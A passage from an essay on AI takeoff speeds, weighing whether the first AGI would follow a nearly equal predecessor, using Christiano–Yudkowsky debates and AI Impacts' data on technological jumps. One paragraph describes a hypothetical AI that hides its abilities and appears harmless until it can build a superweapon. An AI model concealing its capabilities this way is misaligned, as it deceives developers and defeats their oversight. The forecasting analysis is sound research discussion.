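| 8 times | 84 | 36 | 21 |
| 16 times | 180 | 48 | 22.5 |

All three systems start with the same ability and improve themselves. After a year, nobody could tell them apart by their scores alone, but one takes fifteen years to become sixteen times as intelligent and another takes less than two years.

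Adding the work of other people shows what happens at the crossover. If their contribution is a constant H, then

dI/dt = (H + cI)/R

At the crossover, cI equals H, so the system improves twice as fast as it would with people alone. A predecessor with 10 percent less ability would already improve 1.9 times as fast. To improve ten times as fast as with people alone, the system would have to be nine times as intelligent as it was at the crossover. In this model, the rate of improvement rises smoothly through the crossover, so any sudden acceleration would require a sudden drop in recalcitrance or a sudden rise in effort.

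Bostrom gave reasons to think recalcitrance might be low around human level. An AI that had just learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb the contents of the internet, and its developers might be able to run it on much more hardware. But these gains are available only if earlier systems haven't already made them. A predecessor that could read almost as well would have absorbed most of the same material, and if it was commercially useful, its developer would probably have bought the hardware. Both reasons are therefore strongest if the system before the first human-level AI was much less capable.

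### A fixed bar or a moving one

Some readers have objected that Bostrom leaves it unclear what a superintelligence has to surpass. The comparison could be with humans as they were in 2014, or with the people and rival AI projects around when the superintelligence appears, which would be improving too. His human baseline refers to the technology "currently available", which suggests a fixed level. He defines superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest, but this doesn't settle which comparison he means.

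Suppose that over five years the leading AI becomes 100 times as capable as the 2014 human baseline, while people elsewhere, using other companies' AI systems, become 50 times as capable. The takeoff is then complete by the fixed standard, but by the moving standard the leading AI is twice as capable as its competition, which hardly counts as "greatly" exceeding it. Hanson could agree that the fixed standard had been met without giving up anything he argued in 2008.

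A moving standard would also change where takeoff starts, because a representative adult who can use the latest technology can use the first AGI's predecessor. Suppose an adult scores 60 on a test alone and 75 with help from the best existing AI, which scores 55 by itself. A new AI that scores 65 would pass the fixed standard of 60 but not the moving standard of 75. The first AGI would arrive later under the moving standard, because it would have to match a person working with its predecessor, much like the partnership Good described.

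The right standard depends on the purpose. We need a fixed standard to measure how fast AI improves, because two systems measured only against each other could both improve enormously and appear to have made no progress. But to judge whether one company could overpower everyone else, we have to compare its system with what everyone else has at the time.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued that AI might move through the human range very quickly, in which case even a human-level starting point could give almost no warning. On a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible superintelligences, a dull person and Einstein would be very close together, though we tend to picture them at opposite ends. Their brains are about the same size and have the same basic design. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky attributed Einstein's advantage to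 a few minor genetic quirks that no training in rational thinking could match.

If so, an AI that took decades to reach the level of a dull human might pass Einstein only a little later. People would dismiss it as stupid and then, perhaps a few improvements later, find it smarter than all of them. If AGI means matching an average adult, the system just before the first AGI could be one that hardly anyone took seriously.

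But a short distance on a scale of possible minds could still take a long time to cross. Small differences between brains can have large effects on what people achieve, and engineers may find those differences hard to reproduce. The history of AI gives some evidence of how long the crossing takes, at least for single tasks.

Chess programs took about thirty years to go from amateur to world-champion level. Mac Hack was playing against amateurs in tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs played at a weak amateur level for decades. By 2013 the best could beat a professional if given a four-stone head start, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, without a head start. On ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, the best systems went from roughly the error rate of a lightly trained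 human to below that of a well-trained one between 2013 and 2015.

The human range has been wide in some tasks and fairly narrow in others, and its width seems to depend a great deal on the method. Yudkowsky noted in *Hard Takeoff* that a program like Deep Blue, which searched through enormous numbers of moves, needed exponentially more computing to improve steadily, while a human player could improve steadily with steady study. A program with a better method could therefore cross the same range much faster, which fits AlphaGo's rapid progress at the top of Go.

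None of these programs did the research that produced its successor. The times show how fast ordinary progress crosses the human range, and an AI that sped up its own development could be quicker. But a general AI would not cross the human range in every ability at once. It might pass the best humans at mathematics while remaining below average at running a long project, and its developers would have years of experience with its mathematical ability before they saw it run long projects well.

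Progress within one system's training is also different from progress between systems. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero crossed the entire human range in less than a week. It started with random moves and within three days was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. But another version of AlphaGo had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, earlier that year, so the best Go program was already superhuman before AlphaGo Zero started training.

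## 2018–2020: how good the second-best system would be

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that the first AGI would have a strong predecessor, as AlphaGo Zero did, and that this earlier system would be nearly as capable and already transforming the world. In Christiano's view, people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one disagree mainly about this earlier system, and can agree about what a superintelligence would eventually do.

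### A slightly worse version comes first

His argument has four steps:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself.
2. So before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
3. The slightly worse AI would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
4. So the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed.

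The slightly worse AI would have a slightly worse predecessor too, and so on back through a long series of systems, each a little weaker and less disruptive than its successor. Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. If an AGI can improve itself, a somewhat worse AI can too, only more slowly. Earlier systems would then have started the acceleration before the first AGI arrived, and the AGI would add to it.

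Step 3 is the weakest, because a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the results. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes 90 percent of these tasks, while one that is right 99 percent of the time completes only 37 percent. The two would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but a company would trust only the better one to work alone. But the company could have a person check the weaker AI's work after every ten steps. That AI would get through 90 percent of those stretches without a mistake, so it could be valuable long before it could work unsupervised.

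Yudkowsky rejected step 3 in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He denied that an AI with 95 percent of the technology must have even a tenth of the impact.

Christiano thought the best argument against him was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, yet only humans built a civilization. If the system before the first AGI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the AGI would seem to appear suddenly. He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or engineering, which arose in humans as a side effect. AI developers, he argued, will make each system as useful as they can, so the one just before AGI should be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

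This makes chimpanzees poor evidence for a jump, but it doesn't rule one out. If useful research depends on a method that nobody has found, developers might put in a great deal of effort and still produce something like a very well-trained chimpanzee.

### Four years before one

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano used the output test described earlier. He predicted that world output would complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means it grows just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

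The four years have to end before the single year begins. Otherwise the prediction would be trivially true, since any year in which a growing economy doubles is part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

An economy can fail this test without any jump. Suppose the growth rate rises smoothly, multiplying by k every year. The number of times output doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling is then

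(1 − k⁻⁴) / (k − 1)

If the growth rate rises by half each year (k = 1.5), output triples in those four years and the prediction comes true. If the growth rate triples each year (k = 3), output rises by only about 40 percent and the prediction fails. The threshold is slightly below k = 2. The test therefore measures how quickly growth accelerates, which is only indirectly related to how far the first AGI is ahead of its predecessor.

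AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, searched economic history for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only in the distant past, such as between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. This favors a slow takeoff, but estimates of output that far back are very rough, and the world economy has never grown at close to 100 percent a year.

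World output also may not reflect enormous technical progress. Suppose statisticians measure it with a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper. The whole basket then costs 55 percent of what it did, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the money still buys only twice as much, because the other half costs the same as before. An intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies might barely affect world output for some time, especially if regulators or slow construction held back its use.

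Eight years after *Takeoff speeds*, people were still arguing online about whether takeoff had begun. Some thought it had, because AI systems that were not AGI already made programmers and mathematicians more productive. Others pointed out that world output had not doubled in four years and that AI had no discernible effect on it. By Christiano's test, the doubters are right that the question is unsettled. Yudkowsky also expected roughly normal growth until AGI abruptly ended it, so normal growth today is consistent with both his view and Christiano's. The size of the steps between leading models is better early evidence, because researchers can measure it before the economy changes.

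### Converting a jump into years

The first step of Christiano's argument depends partly on the history of technology, in which he considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) collects many possible exceptions.

In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts measured each jump by calculating how many years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracting the years that had actually passed.

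Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are a good example. The highest such temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and stood somewhat above 30 kelvin in 1986. In 1987 a compound called YBa2Cu3O7 raised it to over 90 kelvin, an increase of a little under 60. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the jump was worth 140 years of progress.

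Even this jump had a predecessor, a related material that set the 1986 record. That record was 26 years ahead of the trend, although the leading theory seemed to rule out superconductors much above 30 kelvin. The new kind of material first appeared in a much weaker form, as Christiano would expect. But physicists had only a year's warning, and they could not tell from the temperature alone how large the next step would be.

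The size of a jump also depends on the curve people were extrapolating. The researchers normally assumed that progress was linear or exponential. By that standard, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had followed a curve that, like Moravec's, rises to infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. If AI progress were following Moravec's curve, someone expecting exponential growth could likewise mistake the next point on the curve for a sudden leap.

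### Ten large jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching the web for images of abrupt graphs. They then picked cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Because they didn't choose cases at random, the frequencies are at best a loose upper limit for similar technologies, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

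They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more, and fifteen had one worth at least a century. Many of these occurred in sparse or erratic data, where a surprising new point means little. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, therefore counted separately the jumps that she judged to be clear departures from an established trend. Ten events caused a clear jump of more than a century:

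| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
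| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Some of these jumps mattered little in practice. Passengers never needed a ship as large as the *Great Eastern*, and the Paris Gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as a ship's size, compared with 0.7 in other measures. This supports Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, since progress seems smoother on the things people most want to improve.

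Two of the 38 trends were about AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates in the ImageNet contest from 2010 to 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more. However, the ImageNet trend covered only two years, and neither trend measured general ability.

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Early airplanes were not much faster than ocean liners and could fly only short distances. Their speed and range both improved, but their speed didn't count toward the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By the time they reached that range in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The previous record holder was a ship, even though the airplane that beat it was preceded by another airplane with a somewhat shorter range.

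AI could make the same kind of leap. Suppose AI systems become excellent at every part of research but can't plan a long project at all. A modest improvement in planning could then let a company use all the other abilities at once. The number of completed projects would jump, but people who tracked each ability separately could see the jump coming, much as engineers could have predicted the intercontinental missile by comparing the progress of rockets and airplanes.

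### How common is a jump?

On average, each trend had a clear jump of more than a century's progress about once in a thousand years, which is a chance of about one in a thousand in any given year. But the first AGI is the system that passes a particular level of ability, and a large jump passes many levels at once. Grace found that such jumps made up about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends she studied. If we know nothing else about where the AGI level lies, 14 percent is therefore a better starting estimate of the chance that a jump carries AI past it than one in a thousand. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers were looking for jumps and a few extreme cases contribute much of the total.

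Other counts produced different rates. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* had sampled 50 technologies more or less at random and thought the true rate of big discontinuities was well above the 5 percent assumed in the discussion. The comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities* put the number of discontinuities at 12 out of 50. If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the commenter supposed, the rate would be 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. AI Impacts itself found a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 percent. These figures are shares of technologies that had a large jump at some point in their history, so none of them is the probability that AGI will arrive in one.

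Nuclear weapons are the most troubling precedent because they mattered so much. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists four possible reasons for the jump: newly discovered physics, a huge increase in spending, an idea that people understood only when it was already worth a massive effort, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material.

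Like nuclear weapons, AGI might involve huge spending and, if Yudkowsky is right about feedback, a chain reaction. It doesn't share their late discovery, since people have been trying to build it for decades. In the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, two people disagreed about how sudden nuclear weapons were. One argued that learning to produce enough uranium and plutonium was part of the progress, and the other replied that this was choosing a measure to hide a real jump. The same dispute would arise over I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine if its developers had spent years building the hardware for it.

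### From zero to one

AI Impacts excludes jumps from zero, and its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world rose from zero to one, which equaled infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. Every measure that starts at zero makes such a jump once, so these jumps don't show how often established trends jump.

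If a system either is or isn't an AGI, the number of AGIs will also rise from zero to one. The first AGI would then be an infinite jump by definition, even if it was only 1 percent better than its predecessor. In the invented series at the beginning, an AGI bar of 60 produces this result when the best score goes from 55 to 61. To learn how capable the predecessor was, we need a measure on which both systems score above zero, rather than a yes-or-no label.

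A defender of the jump could answer that the first AGI might start high on a new and important measure. The first airplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an insect-sized one first. AI Impacts replies that if a new ability matters, it should also cause a jump in something people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

A suitable measure for an intelligence explosion would be how much AI research a company gets done per dollar. Before the first AGI, the company already does some research with people and weaker AI systems. The first AI that can run an entire project alone raises the number of projects AI runs alone from zero to one, but it speeds up research only if it does better than the people and tools the company already had.

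### Reasons AGI might be different

Even if jumps are rare elsewhere, AGI could have some unusual property that makes one likely. AI Impacts considered eleven possible reasons to expect a jump and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. Many of its answers rely on jumps being rare, so they became somewhat weaker as the group found more jumps. In 2018 it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. By 2020 it had counted 63 events, 15 of which Grace judged to be clear, and she said that jumps were more common than she had thought.

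Human evolution might suggest that a small change in the brain, perhaps just in its size, can bring huge gains. AI Impacts gives the same reply as Christiano about what evolution selected for, and adds that much of human success may come from sharing knowledge through language. The argument from extra hardware faces the same objection as it did in Bostrom's case, that developers would probably have bought the hardware before they reached AGI. The objection is a good one unless a new method suddenly makes much more hardware useful.

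**One simple algorithm.** Intelligence might depend on a single idea that someone could discover in one step. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which may suggest that the idea is simple. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. It also notes that we may already have the algorithm in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and lack only the hardware and some adjustments. Progress would then probably be gradual. Although there is little evidence for it, this is the most useful of the eleven reasons to someone who expects a jump, because a missing idea would explain why the predecessor was weak despite everyone's efforts.

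Developers can copy the first AGI as soon as it exists, and they might start with an enormous workforce because training it probably takes much more computing power than running it. But they could copy its predecessor too, so copying would magnify an existing jump in ability between the two systems rather than create one. For example, if 100,000 copies of the AGI replace 100,000 copies of a system that was 95 percent as productive, the total amount of work rises by only about 5 percent.

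An AI that improves AI might improve ever faster. AI Impacts points out that this need not involve a jump, since each step might be only a little faster than the last. It adds that positive feedback is common, but feedback strong enough to transform the world is very rare. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but a measurement of how strongly AI research feeds back into itself could easily outweigh it. AI Impacts says that good quantitative models might change its mind.

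A machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than the person at some parts. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for every road might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. The usual answer is that people can use the machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with navigation. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for every ability, because a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

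That exception could be important in AI research. Suppose a project has 100 equally long steps, and AI does each step it automates a thousand times faster than a person. With 98 steps automated, the project goes 48 times faster. Automating the 99th step roughly doubles that to 91 times, and automating the last one multiplies it by 11, to a thousand times. The system before the first AGI could therefore do 99 percent of the work and still be much less useful for research than the AGI.

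But this large final gain requires the AI to be extremely fast at everything. If it were only ten times faster than people, automating the last step would raise the project's speed from 9.2 times to 10 times the original. Experiments that take days to run on a computer would also limit the gain.

A small improvement might bring a huge reward if it crosses a threshold, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that a large expected reward would attract so much spending that the costs would cancel most of the gain. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because they were vastly more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same amount of destruction. But this argument is about value for money, and a company that spends a fortune to pass a threshold still has a system far more powerful than its rivals', even if it made a poor investment.

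People differ greatly in ability, and AI will not overtake them at every task at once, so it may not suddenly become much more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better.

The remaining reason is AlphaZero, the program that learned several board games with one method. AI Impacts had not checked whether AlphaZero was a jump. It also wasn't sure that many people had been trying to build one program that played several games well, and jumps are less surprising on a measure few people are trying to improve.

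### Two questions, four answers

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, drew the distinction made earlier between sudden emergence and explosive aftermath. People who say "hard takeoff" often don't say which they mean, as the wiki page *Sudden emergence* points out.

Combining the two questions gives four possible views. Each one implies something about the predecessor:

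| | Very fast progress after AGI | Ordinary progress after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in a jump | The predecessor is far weaker and of little use in AI research. Yudkowsky could hold this view, and so could someone who accepts Good's guess that doubling a machine's cost would make it ultraintelligent. | The predecessor is far weaker. Someone could hold this view who expects one great discovery, followed by sharply diminishing returns. |
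| AGI arrives gradually | The predecessor is nearly as capable and is already speeding up AI research. Christiano and Hanson could hold this view, and Moravec's equations describe it. | The predecessor is nearly as capable, but neither system speeds up research very much. A sceptic about growth such as Thorstad could hold this view. |

Yudkowsky's place in the table depends on what counts as a separate system. His seed AI might have been nearly as good an hour earlier, while the best system anyone else had would still be far weaker. Rivals would see it emerge suddenly, even though the program's records would show that it had improved continuously.

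Garfinkel thought sudden emergence was the less likely of the two hypotheses. He argued that if AGI emerges gradually, its effects may be less abrupt and people may have plenty of time to deal with the risks. An explosive aftermath would then be a less urgent concern, even if it remained possible.

The two hypotheses may still be connected in practice. In 15 of the 38 trends that Grace examined, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. This suggests that a jump to AGI would make fast progress afterward more likely.

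Part of the connection comes from the method, though. The researchers didn't adopt a new, faster trend until they had seen two surprising points in a row, so when progress speeds up, the first points on the faster trend can count as jumps from the slower one. In some technologies, progress also stopped after a jump. After the great pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

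### Fast without a jump

Garfinkel's hope of having plenty of time depends on more than a gradual arrival. Sammy Martin, who wrote about the same debate in 2020, distinguished how fast AI improves from whether its progress is continuous, meaning without sudden jumps in capability. Christiano expected a gap of years between AI powerful enough to make the economy grow 50 percent a year and AI powerful enough to make it grow 100 percent. Martin pointed out that progress could be continuous even if the gap were much shorter.

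In his picture of continuous progress, each component technology improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as people exhaust its possibilities. Many overlapping curves can add up to a steady rise, but there could still be a jump if one curve were much taller and steeper than the rest.

Self-improvement could also cause a real discontinuity if one system ran out of ways to improve its own design and the next, slightly better one kept finding more. This happens in Yudkowsky's model when k passes 1.

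But progress can be too fast to react to even without such a threshold. Suppose each new AI system is 10 percent better than the last. The second arrives six months after the first, the third arrives three months after that, and the wait keeps halving. If the eighth system is the first AGI, its predecessor is only about 9 percent less capable and arrived about three days earlier. All seven improvements together take about a year, compared with three and a half years at the original pace. The AGI therefore arrives about two and a half years ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

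## 2021–2023: arguments that the first AGI could still be a jump

In late 2021 Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* in a series of online conversations with Christiano, Richard Ngo, forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and researcher Carl Shulman. He accepted that any powerful AI would have a slightly less advanced predecessor, but denied that the predecessor had to be nearly as powerful or had to come years rather than hours earlier.

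### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano had explained the gap between chimpanzees and humans by pointing out that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science. In a debate with him, Yudkowsky replied that evolution hadn't selected humans for it either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough to design nuclear plants. Since humans differ little from chimpanzees genetically, he argued, some fairly small change to a brain must make it capable in many subjects at once, and AI developers might find an equivalent change.

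*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds two comparisons in Yudkowsky's favor. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. The step from chimpanzees to humans also took only about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The post concedes that the comparison of timescales is very forced, and nothing ties the pace of AI research to the pace of evolution.

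Evolution may have had little reason to make other animals cleverer. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman cited claims that IQ correlates at 0.6 or more with success at work for scientists and doctors, but at more like 0.2 for simple manual labor. He supposed the figure might be 0.1 or 0.05 for orcas or elephants, which would make intelligence four to ten times less rewarding for them. These are guesses, but if something similar held for chimpanzees, evolution could have left an easy improvement unused for millions of years, while a company selling AI would have a strong reason to look for it.

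Christiano also argued that if generality is so valuable, developers will sacrifice speed and money to get it as early as possible, so it should first appear in an otherwise weak system. Yudkowsky found this plausible, but he expected the developer to respond to such an exciting result by giving the system a hundred times more computing power. He thought the world might not have years to adjust before the larger version arrived.

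Whether anyone could scale up a method a hundredfold depends on how much the first version cost. A million-dollar experiment would become a 100-million-dollar one, which a big company could approve quickly, but a ten-billion-dollar training run would become a trillion-dollar one. The chimpanzee argument therefore works best for a new method first tried on a small scale, in an industry that already owns much larger computers. The predecessor would be general but weak, and the jump would come from running the same method on more hardware.

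The language models of the time had become general in a different way, by learning shallow patterns from enormous amounts of text. In a separate discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

### A chain reaction that sustains itself

Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the mediocre version might come only a month or an hour earlier. He returned to the example of the Chicago reactor, which had been almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining. He said there is a huge difference between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

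That difference takes time to show. Suppose again that people make one improvement and that each improvement leads to k more in the next round. The total number of improvements is then:

| Rounds | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

For the first hundred rounds the two are hard to tell apart. Ten thousand rounds take 27 years if each lasts a day, and less than three hours if each lasts a second. A round that includes training a large model takes weeks or months, so a factor of 1.001 would then produce a very slow explosion.

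*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* also questions whether AI has a critical point. A nuclear reactor has one because it keeps losing neutrons, but an AI can keep its improvements. The post's example is an immortal Elon Musk who can edit his own brain and needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. He can keep that point and go on looking, so he will probably become superintelligent eventually. The speed depends on whether the second point takes him more time than the first, because the easy discoveries are gone, or less, because he is smarter.

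Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were and its ability took closer to a year to double. He questioned why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. After AI overtook humans, the next doublings might take six months and then three. He argued that if one system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, so the explosion would have happened with the earlier system.

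This reply is strong as long as people use the earlier systems. Christiano made an exception for cases where people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, and then change their minds. He thought a hard takeoff very likely in that case. The predecessor would be capable but would have had no chance to speed anything up.

### Predecessors that change little

Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that technology, ability and effect on the world need not rise together. AlphaGo added few new ideas to earlier AI, but it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

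Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later returned to AlphaGo. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and attributed the rapid progress to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. He thought the result had come perhaps a few years early because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. He expected spending on AI research to reach trillions of dollars before AGI, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from 100 billion dollars to a trillion in a single year.

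Yudkowsky doubted that total spending was the right measure. The decisive project might be an odd prototype at the edge of a rich industry, and somebody could spend a billion dollars on the right method before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. The Wright brothers' field was almost empty if it covered only heavier-than-air flight, but fairly crowded if it included balloons and airships. One reader of the debate complained that after any surprise, a gradualist could say the relevant field had been small.

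Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than what it eventually replaces. In a large field, people notice it and invest in it well before it takes the lead. He thought deep learning, solar power and early cars all followed this pattern. People can check for this pattern before the surprise happens, which they can't do with the boundary of a field. It gives less protection against surprise when a private laboratory does all the early work in secret.

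Regulation might also keep a powerful predecessor from changing very much. Yudkowsky saw little benefit in designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day if approval takes far longer than design. He expected similar obstacles to self-driving cars and new housing, which was one reason he predicted normal economic growth until AGI. Christiano replied that plenty of valuable products, such as factories, solar panels and computer chips, would still benefit, and that some countries would allow them.

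Regulation could limit the predecessor's effect on the economy without making the system less capable. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its own system to write code or plan experiments.

Yudkowsky also worried about an AI that hides its abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that needs 800 to build a superweapon, and whose IQ doubles every six months. Its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. Its real ability would rise smoothly, but its developers would see a jump when it stopped pretending. Such hiding is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to judge the first AGI from tests of the system before it.

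### A separate miracle

Shulman expected wildly accelerating progress around the time of AGI, because AI would increasingly contribute to AI research. But he saw no reason to expect a huge leap in algorithms at the same time. If somebody found an algorithm that caused an unprecedented jump in performance, with no cruder versions before it, that would be a "separate, additional miracle" just as the explosion was starting.

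If such leaps happen about once in fifty years and the explosion builds up over two years, the chance of a leap during those two years is about 4 percent, assuming the two are unrelated. Shulman allowed for a somewhat higher chance, because a field is more likely to pass any given milestone during a burst of progress than during a lull. AI Impacts' count of historical jumps supports this. Shulman still thought AI would probably reach the milestone without a leap.

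Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that there is only one event to explain. He regarded general intelligence as something people invent at a particular time. It is the ability to carry out long chains of reasoning about messy physical situations, as humans do in science and technology. An AI with this ability can do AI research as well as physics and engineering, so the leap would cause the explosion, and their timing would not be a coincidence.

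That answers the objection about coincidence, but it assumes that the ability arrives all at once. Another participant asked whether GPT-3, a self-driving Tesla and MuZero (a game-playing program that learns how its environment works) already reasoned about the physical world, but badly. Bensinger excluded the Tesla and MuZero. He could see an argument for including GPT-3 but didn't think it was really reasoning in this way. An invention can also work poorly at first, as the airplane did.

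Shulman also pointed out that AI had passed human ability in many areas over decades, and had learned much of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a human brain. Bensinger accepted this as evidence for a smoother path. He still expected a sudden gain when AI first became able to reason about physical situations, even if that ability came from making existing systems larger.

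### What Christiano's odds were odds of

Christiano did not rule out a fast takeoff. In a comment on the debate, he gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double in one year before it had completed a doubling over four years. He gave perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagined.

The 30 percent includes cases where output fails the four-year test without any jump, so it isn't the probability that the first AGI will be far ahead of its predecessor. The lower figure is closer to that probability, but it isn't a clean estimate either, because Yudkowsky's world also includes secrecy, regulation and a catastrophe. After the debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered the probability they gave Christiano's four-year prediction by about four points, to 69 percent, which was almost the same as his own estimate.

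Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a near-term question on which they disagreed, because both expected fairly steady progress until late in AI's development. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, while Christiano at first put it below 4 percent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached a gold-medal score.

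Yudkowsky made the better forecast, which should count somewhat in his favor. But Christiano had said that a gold medal might come well before AI had massive economic effects, and that only such an early date would surprise him. The result is good evidence that he underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about whether the last step before AGI will be a jump.

### "The very first AGI"

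In early 2023 the argument resumed in the comments under the transcript of Sam Altman's interview. One commenter described a scenario in which "the very first AGI we train explodes like a nuclear bomb" and kills everyone at once. A critic asked what makes a system an AGI. The critic said the scenario was losing plausibility as developers built more intelligent and general systems that persistently did not explode, but only gradually, because nobody had made clear what the prediction meant.

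The commenter who expected a sharp change defined an AGI as a system that can efficiently work out new methods for any problem in any field, including ones it has never seen. The commenter compared this with Turing completeness, the ability of a computing system to run any program given enough time and memory. A system that falls slightly short of Turing completeness is far more limited, and on this view a system slightly short of AGI would likewise be unable to teach itself whatever else it needed.

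But Turing completeness concerns what a machine can eventually compute, however long that takes. The first general AI could likewise be slow or expensive to run. Suppose it needs a million dollars of computing to do research that a person would do in a day for a thousand dollars. If the cost halves every six months, the AI will take about five years to match the person's cost. So even if generality arrived in one step, its effect on research would grow over several years.

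The critic made a similar point about people. Humans can invent new ways to solve problems, but they find most of them through long trial and error and by copying one another. A language model that reasoned in writing might do the same. The critic asked how the other commenter knew that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, was not already an AGI. A user could give it an open-ended goal and let it delegate work to copies of itself. The critic suspected that somebody could use this model to build an AGI in the commenter's sense, although the result would cost more than it was worth.

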